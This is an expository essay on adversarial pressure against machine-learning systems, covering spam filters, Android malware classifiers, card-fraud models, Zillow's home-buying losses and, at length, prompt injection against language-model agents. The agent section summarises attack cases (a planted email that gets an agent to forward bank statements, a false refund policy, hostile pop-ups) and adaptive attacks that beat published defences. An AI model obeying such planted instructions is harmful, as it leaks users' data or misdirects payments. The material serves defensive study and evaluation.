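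The owner could also have lowered the threshold by five points. That would raise the spammer's cost to $22, but the filter would also block any genuine message that scored within those five points. Or the owner could have left the filter alone and limited how many messages each account can send. If the limit halved the spammer's earnings to $10, even the original $12 disguise would not be worth making.

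Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that allows for the spammer's changes. For each incoming message m, it finds the original spam messages that he would have turned into m and adds up their probabilities:

P(m | disguised spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x that the spammer would change into m

A message just under the threshold with several unusually innocent words then counts as suspicious, because the cheapest disguise tends to produce such messages.

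The researchers tested this on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could disguise each spam message by adding up to 20 words. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the original spam messages and all 481 of the disguised ones. The adjusted filter missed 93 of the disguised messages and blocked no genuine mail.

The test gave each side more information than it would have in practice. The spammer knew the filter perfectly, an assumption Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. The filter's owner knew the spammer's exact costs, and the spammer had prepared for the ordinary filter.

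When both sides kept responding, performance swung back and forth between two levels and never settled. The spammer added the most innocent words, and the retrained filter gave those words spam-like scores. He then dropped them, so they became rare in spam and the next filter scored them as innocent again. The adjusted filter still did better than the ordinary one in every round.

Dalvi and colleagues distinguished this from *concept drift*, in which data changes over time regardless of what the filter does. Methods for handling drift don't account for changes made in response to the filter. The researchers also trained both filters on the linguistics list and ran them on a separate email collection, where the filters did only marginally worse than when trained on that collection itself. The ordinary filter thus worked on a new source of mail but missed every message the spammer had disguised.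 By the measurement test, this is evidence that new sources of mail and deliberate disguise are separate problems.

### Drift and evasion in malware

Malicious software, or *malware*, changes constantly, partly because its makers want to escape detection and partly because all software changes. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the combined effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malicious. They scored classifiers by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with *recall* (the share of malicious apps flagged):

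F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers had usually shuffled apps from all years before splitting them into training and test sets. A classifier could then train on close relatives of the malware in its test set, including relatives that appeared later than the test malware. In such a test, two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained only on apps from 2014 and were tested on apps from the next two years, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

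Retraining recovered much of the loss. Each month, Pendlebury and colleagues labelled the apps the classifier was least certain about and added them to the training data. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. The labour shown for DREBIN in the table is based on that rate.

| Apps labelled over two years | Days of labelling | Average monthly F1 |
|---|---|---|
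| None | 0 | 0.58 |
| 709 (1%) | 9 | 0.71 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 90 | 0.80 |
| 17,989 (25%) | 225 | 0.82 |
| 71,988 (all) | 900 | 0.82 |

Nine days of work brought more than half of the possible improvement. Abstention, in which DREBIN instead set aside the apps it was unsure of, raised its F1 to 0.72, but people would have had to check 10,283 apps, more than fourteen times as many as in the 1% scheme. The same method slightly lowered MaMaDroid's F1. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

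Labeling the apps the classifier is least certain about works well for drift but is weak against evasion. If a malicious app is disguised so well that the classifier is confident it is harmless, nobody will label it.

Pendlebury and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as an artificially induced worst case of concept drift. This fits Dalvi's view of the cause, since in both cases the new inputs differ from the training data, but the two views differ on the remedy. Retraining affects what a malware author tries next, but not how Android changes next year. The two-year decline can't settle this disagreement, because it mixes evasion with ordinary changes in both malicious and harmless apps.

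A newer dataset, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), separates them better. It contains 3.2 million files that people had submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. The files are PDFs and programs for Windows, Linux and Android. The training set covers 52 weeks from September 2023, and the main test set covers the next 12. A separate *challenge set* contains 6,315 malicious files that no product detected at first. At least five unrelated products detected each file in a scan 30 or more days later.

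The researchers trained a standard classifier made of many decision trees. When set to flag 1% of harmless files, it caught 94.48% of the malware in the main test, so a few weeks of drift did it little harm. They then tested it on malware families missing from the training data and on the challenge set, each mixed with the same 303,000 harmless files. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the classifier's average precision as it catches more of the malware.

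| Malicious files in the test | Malware as a share of all files | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| All malware from the next 12 weeks | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families missing from training | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Files that first escaped every product | 2.0% | 0.572 |

Random guessing would score the same as the share of malware in the test, so the first figure isn't comparable with the other two. Files that had escaped detection made up a larger share of their test than new families did of theirs, which should have raised the classifier's score, but it still did much worse on them.

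Another reported measure, which doesn't depend on the malware share, is the probability that the classifier gives a random malicious file a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. The classifier fails to do this 0.3% of the time for the main test set and 4.6% of the time for the challenge set, about fifteen times as often.

Drift does not explain the difference well. The challenge files come from all 64 weeks, 52 of which the training set also covers, so most were probably no newer than the training data. The new families all come from later weeks, yet the classifier handled them better.

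The comparison is limited because criminals made the new families too, so it contrasts malware that was merely new with malware that had also escaped detection. Some files may also have escaped by luck. None of their makers had designed them to evade this classifier, which suggests that a file that evades existing products has a good chance of evading a new one. A criminal who could adapt a file to the classifier would presumably do better still.

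The labels also miss the most successful evasions. Joyce and colleagues labeled a file harmless if no product detected it on the later scan. Malware that still went undetected would therefore be labeled harmless, and the classifier would be scored as correct for letting it through.

### Attacks on card-fraud models

When someone pays by card, the fraud system checks details of the payment, such as the amount and the merchant's country, and the history of the card and the shop's terminal. The system uses hand-written rules and a trained model to determine whether to block the payment, and investigators review the few most suspicious payments.

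Reviewers could not check many more payments. People in the euro area made 47.8 billion card payments in the second half of 2025, or about 260 million a day, according to the ECB's *Payments statistics* (2026). If filters wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, reviewers would have 260,000 honest payments to check every day.

Fraud labels also arrive late. Until a cardholder reports a fraudulent payment, the bank records it as genuine. If reports typically take a month, a model retrained today learns from last month's successful frauds labelled as genuine payments. Investigators can label payments sooner, but only those that already looked suspicious, so they miss the successful evasions. The wait can be longer for malware. Pendlebury and colleagues cite research showing that antivirus verdicts take about a year to stabilise.

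The thief works under pressure too. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that he has a limited number of cards, the bank may block each one, and a method that works today may fail after the next update. Someone attacking an image classifier can often test hundreds of versions before using one, but each of the thief's tests is a real payment. In his favour, a fraudulent payment doesn't have to look normal to a person, because a person will probably never see it.

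Lunghi and colleagues built an attack for these conditions, in which a program learns by trial and error how to set the payment details that a thief controls, such as the amount. In the hardest version, the program has no access to the history of the card or the terminal. The researchers tested the attack on artificial payment data against two models, a neural network and a *random forest*, which takes a vote among many decision trees. A simple rule also rejected payments with extreme values. The attack success rate is the share of fraudulent payments attempted so far that the system accepted.

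| Model | Ordinary frauds missed | Success over first 300 attempts | Success over first 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 19% | 80% | 97% |
| Random forest | 18% | 24% | 28% |

A bank that compared the models on ordinary fraud would have seen almost no difference between them, but under attack one was nearly useless and the other only somewhat worse than before. By the measurement test, this is evidence for two problems.

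The forest's advantage shrank on real payments that European cardholders made in 2013. With half of the features hidden from the attacker, 95% of attacks succeeded against the network and 89% against the forest over 4,000 attempts. But the dataset's publishers had disguised its features, so Lunghi and colleagues had to pick at random which ones the attacker could control. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) also reports that card-fraud models trained on real transactions are vulnerable, including to attacks developed against a different model.

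These results don't show how often attacks would succeed against a working bank. Lunghi and colleagues used a simplified system with no investigators and equal numbers of honest and fraudulent payments, and they did not update it during the attack. They also didn't count the cost of the cards.

That cost can make fraud unprofitable even when a system accepts many fraudulent payments. Suppose the system accepts each fraudulent payment with probability q and blocks the card at the first refusal. A stolen card then yields q/(1 − q) successful payments on average, which is about 32 at the neural network's 97% acceptance rate and about 0.4 at the forest's 28%. If each payment brings in €100, a card is worth roughly €3,200 against the neural network and €39 against the forest. A thief who pays €50 per card would lose an average of €11 per card against the forest. The formula assumes that payments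 are independent, but in practice a run of them changes the card's history and may make the next one look more suspicious.

### What the official fraud rates measure

The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank reported that payment fraud in the European Economic Area totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion the year before. This was about 0.002% of the value of payments. For the second half of 2025, Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) gives central bank figures of around nine million fraudulent payments in the euro area, worth €1.9 billion. The ECB counted 83.5 billion non-cash payments worth €117.8 trillion, so fraud accounted for about one payment in 9,300 and 0.0016% of the value.

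The rate by value is so low partly because large bank transfers dominate the total. For cards alone, fraud accounted for 0.016% of payments in the first half of 2025, or one in 6,250, according to Cyprus Mail's *Fraudsters target high-value credit transfers in Cyprus as losses double* (2026).

These figures show that payment systems lose little to fraud relative to the money they move, but not how well the filters work. The figures include only successful frauds that somebody reported, not attempts. A million frauds get through whether a filter stops 90% of ten million attempts or none of one million.

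Other defences may deserve much of the credit. European law requires strong customer authentication for many payments, so the payer must prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. The EBA found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where this law doesn't apply. These payments may differ in other ways, but a gap that large suggests authentication prevents a lot of fraud.

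British banks publish an estimate of how much fraud they stop. In the first half of 2026 they prevented £810.5 million of *unauthorised* fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, and lost £343.5 million to it, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*, a summary of the industry's half-year report. By that count they stopped about 70% of this fraud by value. But the banks compiled the estimate themselves, and nobody can be sure that every blocked payment was fraudulent.

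According to the same report, losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 2% in a year, while losses from scams in which victims send the money themselves rose by 22%, to £316 million. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, says that better detection and authentication are pushing criminals towards these scams. The cost game predicts this shift when one method becomes more expensive and another doesn't.

Scams also defeat the usual fallback, which is to ask the customer to confirm any payment the bank is unsure about. This stops a thief with a stolen card with little inconvenience to anyone else, but a customer whom a criminal has deceived will confirm. The payment may look entirely familiar to the system because the right person makes it and gives the right codes.

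### Bounded losses

Banks can tolerate beatable filters because they can limit what an attacker gains by beating them. Let L be the most that one fraudulent payment can take, r the number that succeed per day through a particular flaw, and T the number of days before the bank closes it. Then:

Loss from the flaw ≤ r × T × L

If payments are limited to €100 each (L), 1,000 fraudulent payments succeed a day (r) and the bank takes three days to respond (T), it loses at most €300,000. The bank can reduce L with payment limits, r with limits on each card or account, and T with better monitoring, all without predicting which attack will come. The limits also discourage attackers, as the cap on messages did for the spammer.

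Card fraud in the euro area cost about 1.5 cents per card payment in the second half of 2025, assuming that 79% of the nine million frauds were on cards and that each caused a €100 loss. The average card payment was €39, so losses of that size are an ordinary business expense.

This is a good reply to the claim that no beatable system should operate in a contested setting, but it doesn't justify confinement. The bank can rely on its filter because a failure costs little and doesn't last long, and both would be true even if the filter couldn't distinguish familiar payments from unfamiliar ones.

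The limit has to protect whoever bears the loss. The average fraudulent bank transfer in the euro area was €1,800 in the second half of 2025, and many are far larger. The EBA reports that customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024. A loss that is trivial to the payment system can be a customer's savings. British banks returned 65% of scam losses to victims in the first half of 2026, and British rules require refunds on eligible claims of up to £85,000. Refunds spread the loss and give banks a reason to improve their filters.

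The estimate of r can also be wrong if a method spreads among thieves, as the cash-machine trick did. Each payment would still be small, but the number of successful thefts could rise faster than any single bank expected.

For malware, L often has no natural value. One file that gets through may let an intruder copy a company's records or shut down its whole network. At the detection rate Joyce and colleagues measured, an attacker who sends different malicious files has an even chance of getting one through after about twelve tries, if the tries are independent. If he can first test files on his own copy of the product, he may need to send only one. Antivirus products eventually caught all the files in the challenge set, but detecting a file a month after a theft doesn't make the stolen records secret again.

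An organisation can limit the damage from missed malware in other ways. Backups reduce the harm from deleted or locked files, and separate networks and restricted accounts keep one infected computer from reaching the rest. A filter that misses 5% of new malware is then still worth having, because it greatly reduces the number of infections that staff have to clean up. But a hospital with no backups and all its treatment systems on one open network could lose everything to the first malicious file that gets past the filter, however many it had stopped before.

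## Language-model agents that read hostile text

Unlike a spam filter, which only decides whether a message gets through, a *language-model agent* may act on what it reads. The agent is a program that combines a language model, which produces text in response to text, with tools for tasks such as searching the web, answering email, issuing refunds or deleting files. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. In *prompt injection*, a stranger plants text that the agent treats as an instruction. For example, a user might ask her agent to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward her bank statements to the sender. If the agent obeys, the sender gets the statements without breaking into her computer or learning her password.

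A *jailbreak* is a related attack in which the user is the attacker and asks the model for something forbidden. The model can safely refuse that request. In prompt injection, the user is honest and still needs the summary they asked for, so an agent that refuses the task also fails the user.

### Whether the planted text is unfamiliar

A language model receives the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and a stranger's email as one run of text. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes agents' vulnerability to models' inability to reliably distinguish the user's instructions from outside data. A familiarity gate doesn't correct this fault, because requests and instructions are common in ordinary email. The agent may need to follow some of them, such as the steps for installing a program.

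In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) define an injection by the authority of its source instead of by its wording. In one of their examples, an online marketplace asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and tells it to base the refund on the order record, which supports a refund of $899.99. The buyer's evidence cites a false refund policy that would raise the amount to $1,074.99. His message is relevant to the task and resembles what honest buyers write, but it is an attack because a buyer has no authority to set refund policy. If the marketplace had asked the agent only what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be ordinary misinformation, because he is the right source for that answer. The boundary is harder to draw for a shopping agent, which has to rely on sellers' own descriptions.

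Like the expensive apple at the self-checkout, the buyer's message does harm without leaving the familiar regime. The agent fails because it can't tell whose instructions count, and the same fault can cause accidents. If a colleague forwards a month-old conversation containing the line "please cancel the hotel", which was meant for somebody else, the agent may cancel this month's booking. By the cause test, the accident and the attack are one problem. More examples of ordinary email may not solve it, because the same words can be an instruction in one message and data in another.

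### Fixed tests and adaptive ones

Developers have usually tested defences against fixed lists of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. Some of the defences guard against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers used programs that propose an attack, observe the result and revise the attack. These programs succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The rates can't be used to rank the defences because the researchers mostly kept each defence's original definition of a successful attack.

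The defences against prompt injection work in several ways, and all of them did badly:

- Two defences mark outside text or repeat the user's request after it. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive ones more than 95%.
- Meta-SecAlign trains the model to ignore injected instructions. Attack success on AgentDojo rose from a reported 2% to 96%.
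- Four detectors screen text with a separate model. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard.
- MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and checks whether it tries to take the same actions. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this check and 95% with it.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of tasks and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the contestants, because only one of the hundreds of people had to succeed in each case. But an agent that reads public web pages faces a similar risk, since any number of strangers can attack it and only one needs to succeed.

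The researchers concluded that real attacks "will inevitably be out of distribution". This is consistent with the refund example because the two claims refer to different distributions. An attack can be unlike anything in the developer's collection of attacks and still look like an ordinary email. A detector trained on that collection may then miss the attack, while a familiarity gate passes it because it looks ordinary.

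A defence that attackers break 90% of the time may still be useful if breaking it takes enough computing power. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left this out. They gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much it would take. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on commodity hardware offers no real security, but they grant that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. An attacker can also use the result of one search against many victims, because text on a popular page reaches every agent that visits it.

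### Hostile and harmless pop-ups

Agents that browse the web face a further risk from pop-ups. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences for agents that see only a picture of the screen and eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. A program had up to ten attempts to adapt each pop-up to the defence. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a false sign-in page or granted a permission before the defence intervened. On average, about 92% of attacks succeeded against each kind of agent.

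That average is weak evidence about adaptation, because most of the defences left the success rate of fixed pop-ups roughly unchanged. Without any defence, fixed pop-ups succeeded in 92% of runs against the agents that saw only the screen and 89% against the others. The pop-ups looked like routine notices, such as a request to sign in again, and the screen did not show their harmful destination.

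Where a defence had been effective against fixed pop-ups, adapting them made them much more successful. SnapGuard, which raises most of its alarms by measuring how complex a screenshot is, had cut the success rate of fixed pop-ups to 24% against screen-only agents and 16% against the others. Adapted pop-ups succeeded 78% and 81% of the time, respectively. All the agents ran on one small open model, but without further changes the adapted pop-ups also succeeded against two other open models, at average rates between 84% and 95%.

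The researchers then retrained one detector on their attack pages, and it stopped every fixed attack. To measure false alarms, they replaced the hostile notices with legitimate ones. The original detector flagged 1% of these harmless pop-ups. The retrained one flagged 39% for screen-only agents and 77% for the others, so it had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. By the remedy test, this is evidence for two problems, because training against chosen inputs made the detector worse on harmless ones.

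In that part of the study, the researchers counted only the detector's alarms. A fuller comparison would also count how often the agents themselves make mistakes when a harmless but unexpected pop-up appears.

False alarms matter more when an alarm ends the task. When some detectors find something suspicious, they discard the whole message, including the parts the user needs. He and colleagues tested one of them, PromptGuard, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Under one fixed attack, PromptGuard cut the share of tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted from 46% to 0.2%. But the agent completed the user's own task only 16% of the time, down from 32% without a defence. On the fallback test, discarding the message is therefore safe against an attacker who wants the bank statements, but not against one who only wants the task to fail, because it now fails more often.

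### More attacks or more varied ones

Developers also train the agent's model on attacks, as KataGo's developers did with only temporary success. Automated attackers can supply thousands of examples. He et al. tested whether training on the attacks of an attacker that finds more of them makes the agent safer.

The researchers ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 simulated tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks, with 7,132 successful attacks in total. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33%, with 4,282 in total. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each attacker's successful attacks, then tested both copies on 40 preselected AgentDojo tasks. The tests used three attacks absent from training, two of which adapted to the agent's responses. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task, and the worst-case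 rate is the highest of the three attack success rates.

The copy trained on the larger set had a worst-case rate of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the other. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method. The first method rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. The second trains it to copy the actions it would have taken without the attack. The researchers also built their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

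| Model and training method | PISmith's attacks | RL-Hammer's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 47.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 12.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reward | 27.5% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, copying | 20.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith supplied more attacks than RL-Hammer for both models, but its attacks gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons. With only 40 tasks, the largest gap is 19 tasks against 11, and the other three are one or two tasks. The study is good evidence that a larger set of attacks doesn't guarantee a safer agent, but weak evidence that it makes the agent less safe.

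The training method mattered more than the choice between those two sets. With the same 7,132 attacks, copying gave a worst-case rate of 12.5% instead of 47.5%. But copying also lowered Qwen3-4B's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 62% to 54%, while reward training left it at 61%.

He and colleagues suspect that the larger set lacked variety. Because an automated attacker is rewarded for success, it can keep rewording a trick that works. To measure variety, they had a language model describe how each attack worked and grade how well the tricks found so far explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's grade levelled off early, and PISmith's stagnated or fell. The researchers had not checked the grades against human judgement. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that another automated attacker's attacks also became less varied, for at least 22 of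 25 target behaviours in three training runs.

PIPETTE-Red earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a trick that earlier ones don't explain. Its attacks gave the lowest worst-case rate in every row of the table. It also produced the most attacks for each model, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of number. For Qwen3-4B it collected 8,299 attacks, only 16% more than PISmith, while the worst-case rate under reward training fell from 47.5% to 20%. The earlier increase from 4,282 to 7,132 brought no such benefit, so the number of attacks alone probably doesn't explain the drop. A direct test would train on equally large sets that differ only in variety.

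The complete PIPETTE method also teaches the agent to reason before it acts. The agent checks whether the text it has just read contains an instruction, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. The researchers tested three models with fixed attacks and with an adaptive search of up to 248 attempts per task.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed before training | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive search | Adaptive search after PIPETTE |
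|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 40% | 13% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 94% | 18% | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 47% | 92.5% | 10% |

Neither skill at ordinary tasks nor resistance to fixed attacks predicted how often the adaptive search would succeed. Llama-8B and Qwen3.6-27B resisted fixed attacks about equally well, but the search succeeded four times as often against Qwen3.6-27B. Some of Llama-8B's resistance may be due to incompetence, since an agent that fails at most of its user's tasks may also fail at the attacker's.

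PIPETTE did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. Qwen3.6-27B still completed 93% of them, and Qwen3-4B improved from 62% to 65%. Training against attacks harmed the pop-up detector's performance on ordinary inputs, but these results show that it need not.

The low rates in the last column depend on a weak attacker. A model with only four billion parameters ran the search, and it had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. When Nasr and colleagues used the same kind of search against Meta-SecAlign, it succeeded 96% of the time, but the version used by He and colleagues succeeded in only 12.5% of tasks. The defended models may account for some of that difference, but a stronger attacker would probably also do better against PIPETTE.

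### The newest models

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) reported that fixed tests had become too easy for leading models. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a large public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To measure how much the attacker's strength matters, Kurakin and colleagues then built an attacker from 16 cooperating agents, which share notes and can submit up to 320 attempts in total.

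The tests used 100 simulated scenarios, each with a harmless action unrelated to the user's request as the attacker's goal. An attack succeeded if the target model took that action with almost exactly the intended details. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model tested, attacks succeeded within 150 attempts in 13% of scenarios and within 320 attempts in 34%. Against three earlier Gemini models and three leading open models, attacks succeeded within 320 attempts in 90% to 99% of scenarios.

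These results came from an attacker that ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When three weaker Gemini models ran the attack instead, Argon resisted all of the first 150 attempts. A developer who tested with only those three could have concluded that prompt injection was solved.

The attacker also appears to learn from its failures. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 13% after 150 attempts would imply this rate after 320:

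1 − (1 − 0.13)^(320/150) = 26%

The actual rate was 34%. Blind guessing would normally slow down as the easy scenarios ran out, so the faster progress suggests that the later attempts were better. When one of the weaker attackers could also read Argon's reasoning, it succeeded in 8% of scenarios within 150 attempts instead of none. Hiding the reasoning denies attackers this feedback, just as hiding a gate's confidence score does.

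The test probably makes the models look more vulnerable than they would be in use, because Google switched off Gemini's product defences and the harmless goals gave the models no sign of danger. In a separate trial, an older Gemini model had its product defences on, and the attack succeeded on only six of 80 AgentDojo tasks, although the attacker was weaker and had just 25 attempts.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) also suggests that models resist attacks more when the attacker's goal is plainly harmful or unrelated to the task. On AgentDojo, attacks with a standard fixed goal succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within three attempts 2% of the time. The rate rose to 6% when the goal was a harmful action close to the user's own task, and to 32% when it was a nearby action that was merely incorrect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had lower rates, which rose in the same order, from 1.5% to 3% and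 7.5%. An incorrect action can still be expensive if it sends a payment to the wrong account or books the wrong flight.

This pattern causes problems for defences that look for suspicious text. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, instead select passages by their relevance to the user's question. They report that this was the only defence in their tests that remained usable against a fully adaptive attacker. Selecting for relevance should help against text that pulls the agent away from its task, but it may not stop the false refund policy, which is highly relevant to the refund.

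### Attacks on the public web

Laboratory success rates don't show how often anyone attacks real agents. Google scanned the public web and found a 32% rise in malicious injections, possibly from a low starting level, but no sophisticated campaigns. Their absence is consistent with the cost game between spammers and filters, because criminals have little reason to run a swarm of agents while simpler fraud is still profitable.

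The scan of public pages is weaker evidence about injections that look ordinary, because scanners can count only what they detect, and a false claim in a buyer's dispute resembles an honest one. The scan also does not cover private email, shared documents or customers' messages to companies. And attackers can change their methods quickly once agents handle enough money to make the effort worthwhile.

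### Limiting what an agent can do

Kurakin and colleagues advise developers not to rely on training the model alone. Developers can instead assume that some injections will succeed and limit what a hijacked agent can do. One rule is that an unsupervised agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Data theft like that in the email example needs all three. If the agent must ask before it sends anything, the planted message can still spoil the summary, but it can't make the agent send out the bank statements on its own.

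The rule doesn't depend on the agent recognising the attack, so an attacker can't get around it by adapting the text. It also prevents some accidents, such as an agent misreading a request and sending a private file to the wrong person. Under the remedy test, accidental and deliberate leaks are therefore one problem. However, many useful assistants combine all three abilities, and they are much less convenient if the user has to approve every message.

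The rule also does little to prevent the inflated refund, which involves no stolen data. Limiting the agent to certain tools doesn't prevent it either, because the agent needs the refund tool to do its job. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues at Amazon, a defence called Progent restricted which tools five language models could use and how. With Progent, attacks caused the intended harm in 15.4% of runs on average, compared with 17% without a defence. A defence that looks for and removes injected text did better overall. It cut the success rate of attacks that told the agent what to do from 15% to 2.4%, but attacks that misstated a current fact, such as the authorised refund, still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

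CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies stricter limits. It divides the work as follows:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the values that the plan needs.
3. The system records where each value came from.
4. Before each action, it checks whether a value from that source may be used there.

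With CaMeL, a stranger's email can supply information for the agent's plan but can't add a step to it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CaMeL reduced attack success to 1.3%, but the agents completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defence.

CaMeL reduced task completion much less on AgentDojo. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B completed 58% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 62% without it, and that fixed attacks succeeded in 1.7% of cases with CaMeL. The reduction was probably larger on the Amazon tasks because they often require the agent to find an important value, such as an amount or a recipient, in material it reads along the way. The Amazon researchers also wrote CaMeL's policies for their tasks, and looser policies might have allowed more tasks to succeed, along with more attacks.

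A narrower limit can sometimes prevent the harm while leaving the agent more useful. The marketplace could block any refund above the amount in its order record, whatever the agent has read or concluded. Evtimov and colleagues recommended this kind of separate check, and it would stop honest mistakes as well as fraud. It works because the correct amount is in a record that the buyer can't change.

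Many harmful actions can't be checked so simply. In 38 of the 90 Amazon cases, the harm was in free text, such as the body of an email, rather than in a structured value such as an amount or an access level. A person could read each email before the agent sends it, but she may approve one that repeats a plausible false claim, just as a deceived bank customer confirms a payment to a criminal.

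## Shops, bargaining and home buying: customers and rivals who choose the inputs

A customer can exploit a pricing system by accepting its price when the error favours her and walking away when it doesn't. She doesn't need to lie to the system or plant anything in its data.

Suppose a company buys houses at prices that a model sets. The model is off by $10,000 on every house, too high as often as too low, so its average error is zero. Owners know what their houses are worth and sell only when the offer is too high. The company then loses $10,000 on every purchase. If e is the offer minus the true value:

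E[e] = 0, but E[e | the owner sells] = $10,000

Economists use the term *adverse selection* for trades in which one side knows more than the other and accepts mainly the deals that are bad for the other side. A home-buying model can fail this way even if every house resembles those in its training data.

The company can suffer this loss even if its errors average zero, but it can predict the loss from their typical size. If errors are symmetric and owners accept every offer above the true value, the loss per purchase equals the average absolute error. The result on the measurement test is therefore mixed, because ordinary test results can predict the harm only if the company looks at the size of its errors and knows how owners decide.

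Lower offers don't solve the problem. If the company cuts every offer by $5,000, owners accept only those that are still $5,000 too high. It can profit only from owners who will take less than their house is worth to sell quickly. Suppose half of the owners would give up $10,000 for speed. From 100 of the original offers, the company then buys 50 overpriced houses and 25 underpriced ones, and loses an average of $3,333 per house. A larger fee than that would make the business profitable.

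Rival buyers add to the loss. Suppose an owner in a hurry sells to the highest bidder, however low the bid. If only one company bids, its errors average out. If four companies bid and their errors are independent, the highest bid is too low only when all four are, which happens one time in 16. With four bidders, the average winning bid is $8,750 too high, even though each model is as accurate as before.

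### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, bought homes directly from owners for about three and a half years, renovated them and resold them. In February 2021 it began using its published estimates of home values as initial cash offers for some homes, according to CNN's *Zillow's home buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI* (2021). Owners could therefore compare the estimate with what they knew about their house before contacting Zillow. That November, Zillow announced it was closing the business. It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported.

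When Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing its home-buying business, it reported a $304 million write-down on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million this way in the fourth quarter. Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices and did not mention selection. On Zillow's earnings call, he said the business had to predict prices three to six months ahead and keep its margin within two percentage points of break-even. Instead, the margin went from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth.

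The housing market did cool during those months. Annual growth in the number of homes sold for between $250,000 and $500,000 fell from 48% in May to about 3%, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2021). *Priced to Sell* (2021) found that Zillow was asking a median of 6.2%, or $29,000, less than it had paid for its 250 listed homes in Phoenix. Zillow's offers had been too low to compete early in the year, so it made its algorithm bid more aggressively just as the market began to soften, according to Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million*.

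The evidence for selection is less direct, and neither of the two sources here measured the effect. Mind Matters (2021), a news and analysis site, argued that owners accept offers that are too high and go to a local agent when offers are too low. *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* adds that the program was likely to overpay whenever a house had a fault that the estimate missed but a slower buyer might have seen.

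The best clue is how many owners accepted Zillow's offers. Zillow's letter to shareholders listed "higher-than anticipated conversion rates" among the causes, according to the economics column *Free exchange*. The column also reports a former employee's claim that Zillow wanted about 50% of owners to accept and that as many as 74% had recently done so. Barton told investors that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer ended up selling to Zillow, so the 74% and 10% figures probably count different stages of the process.

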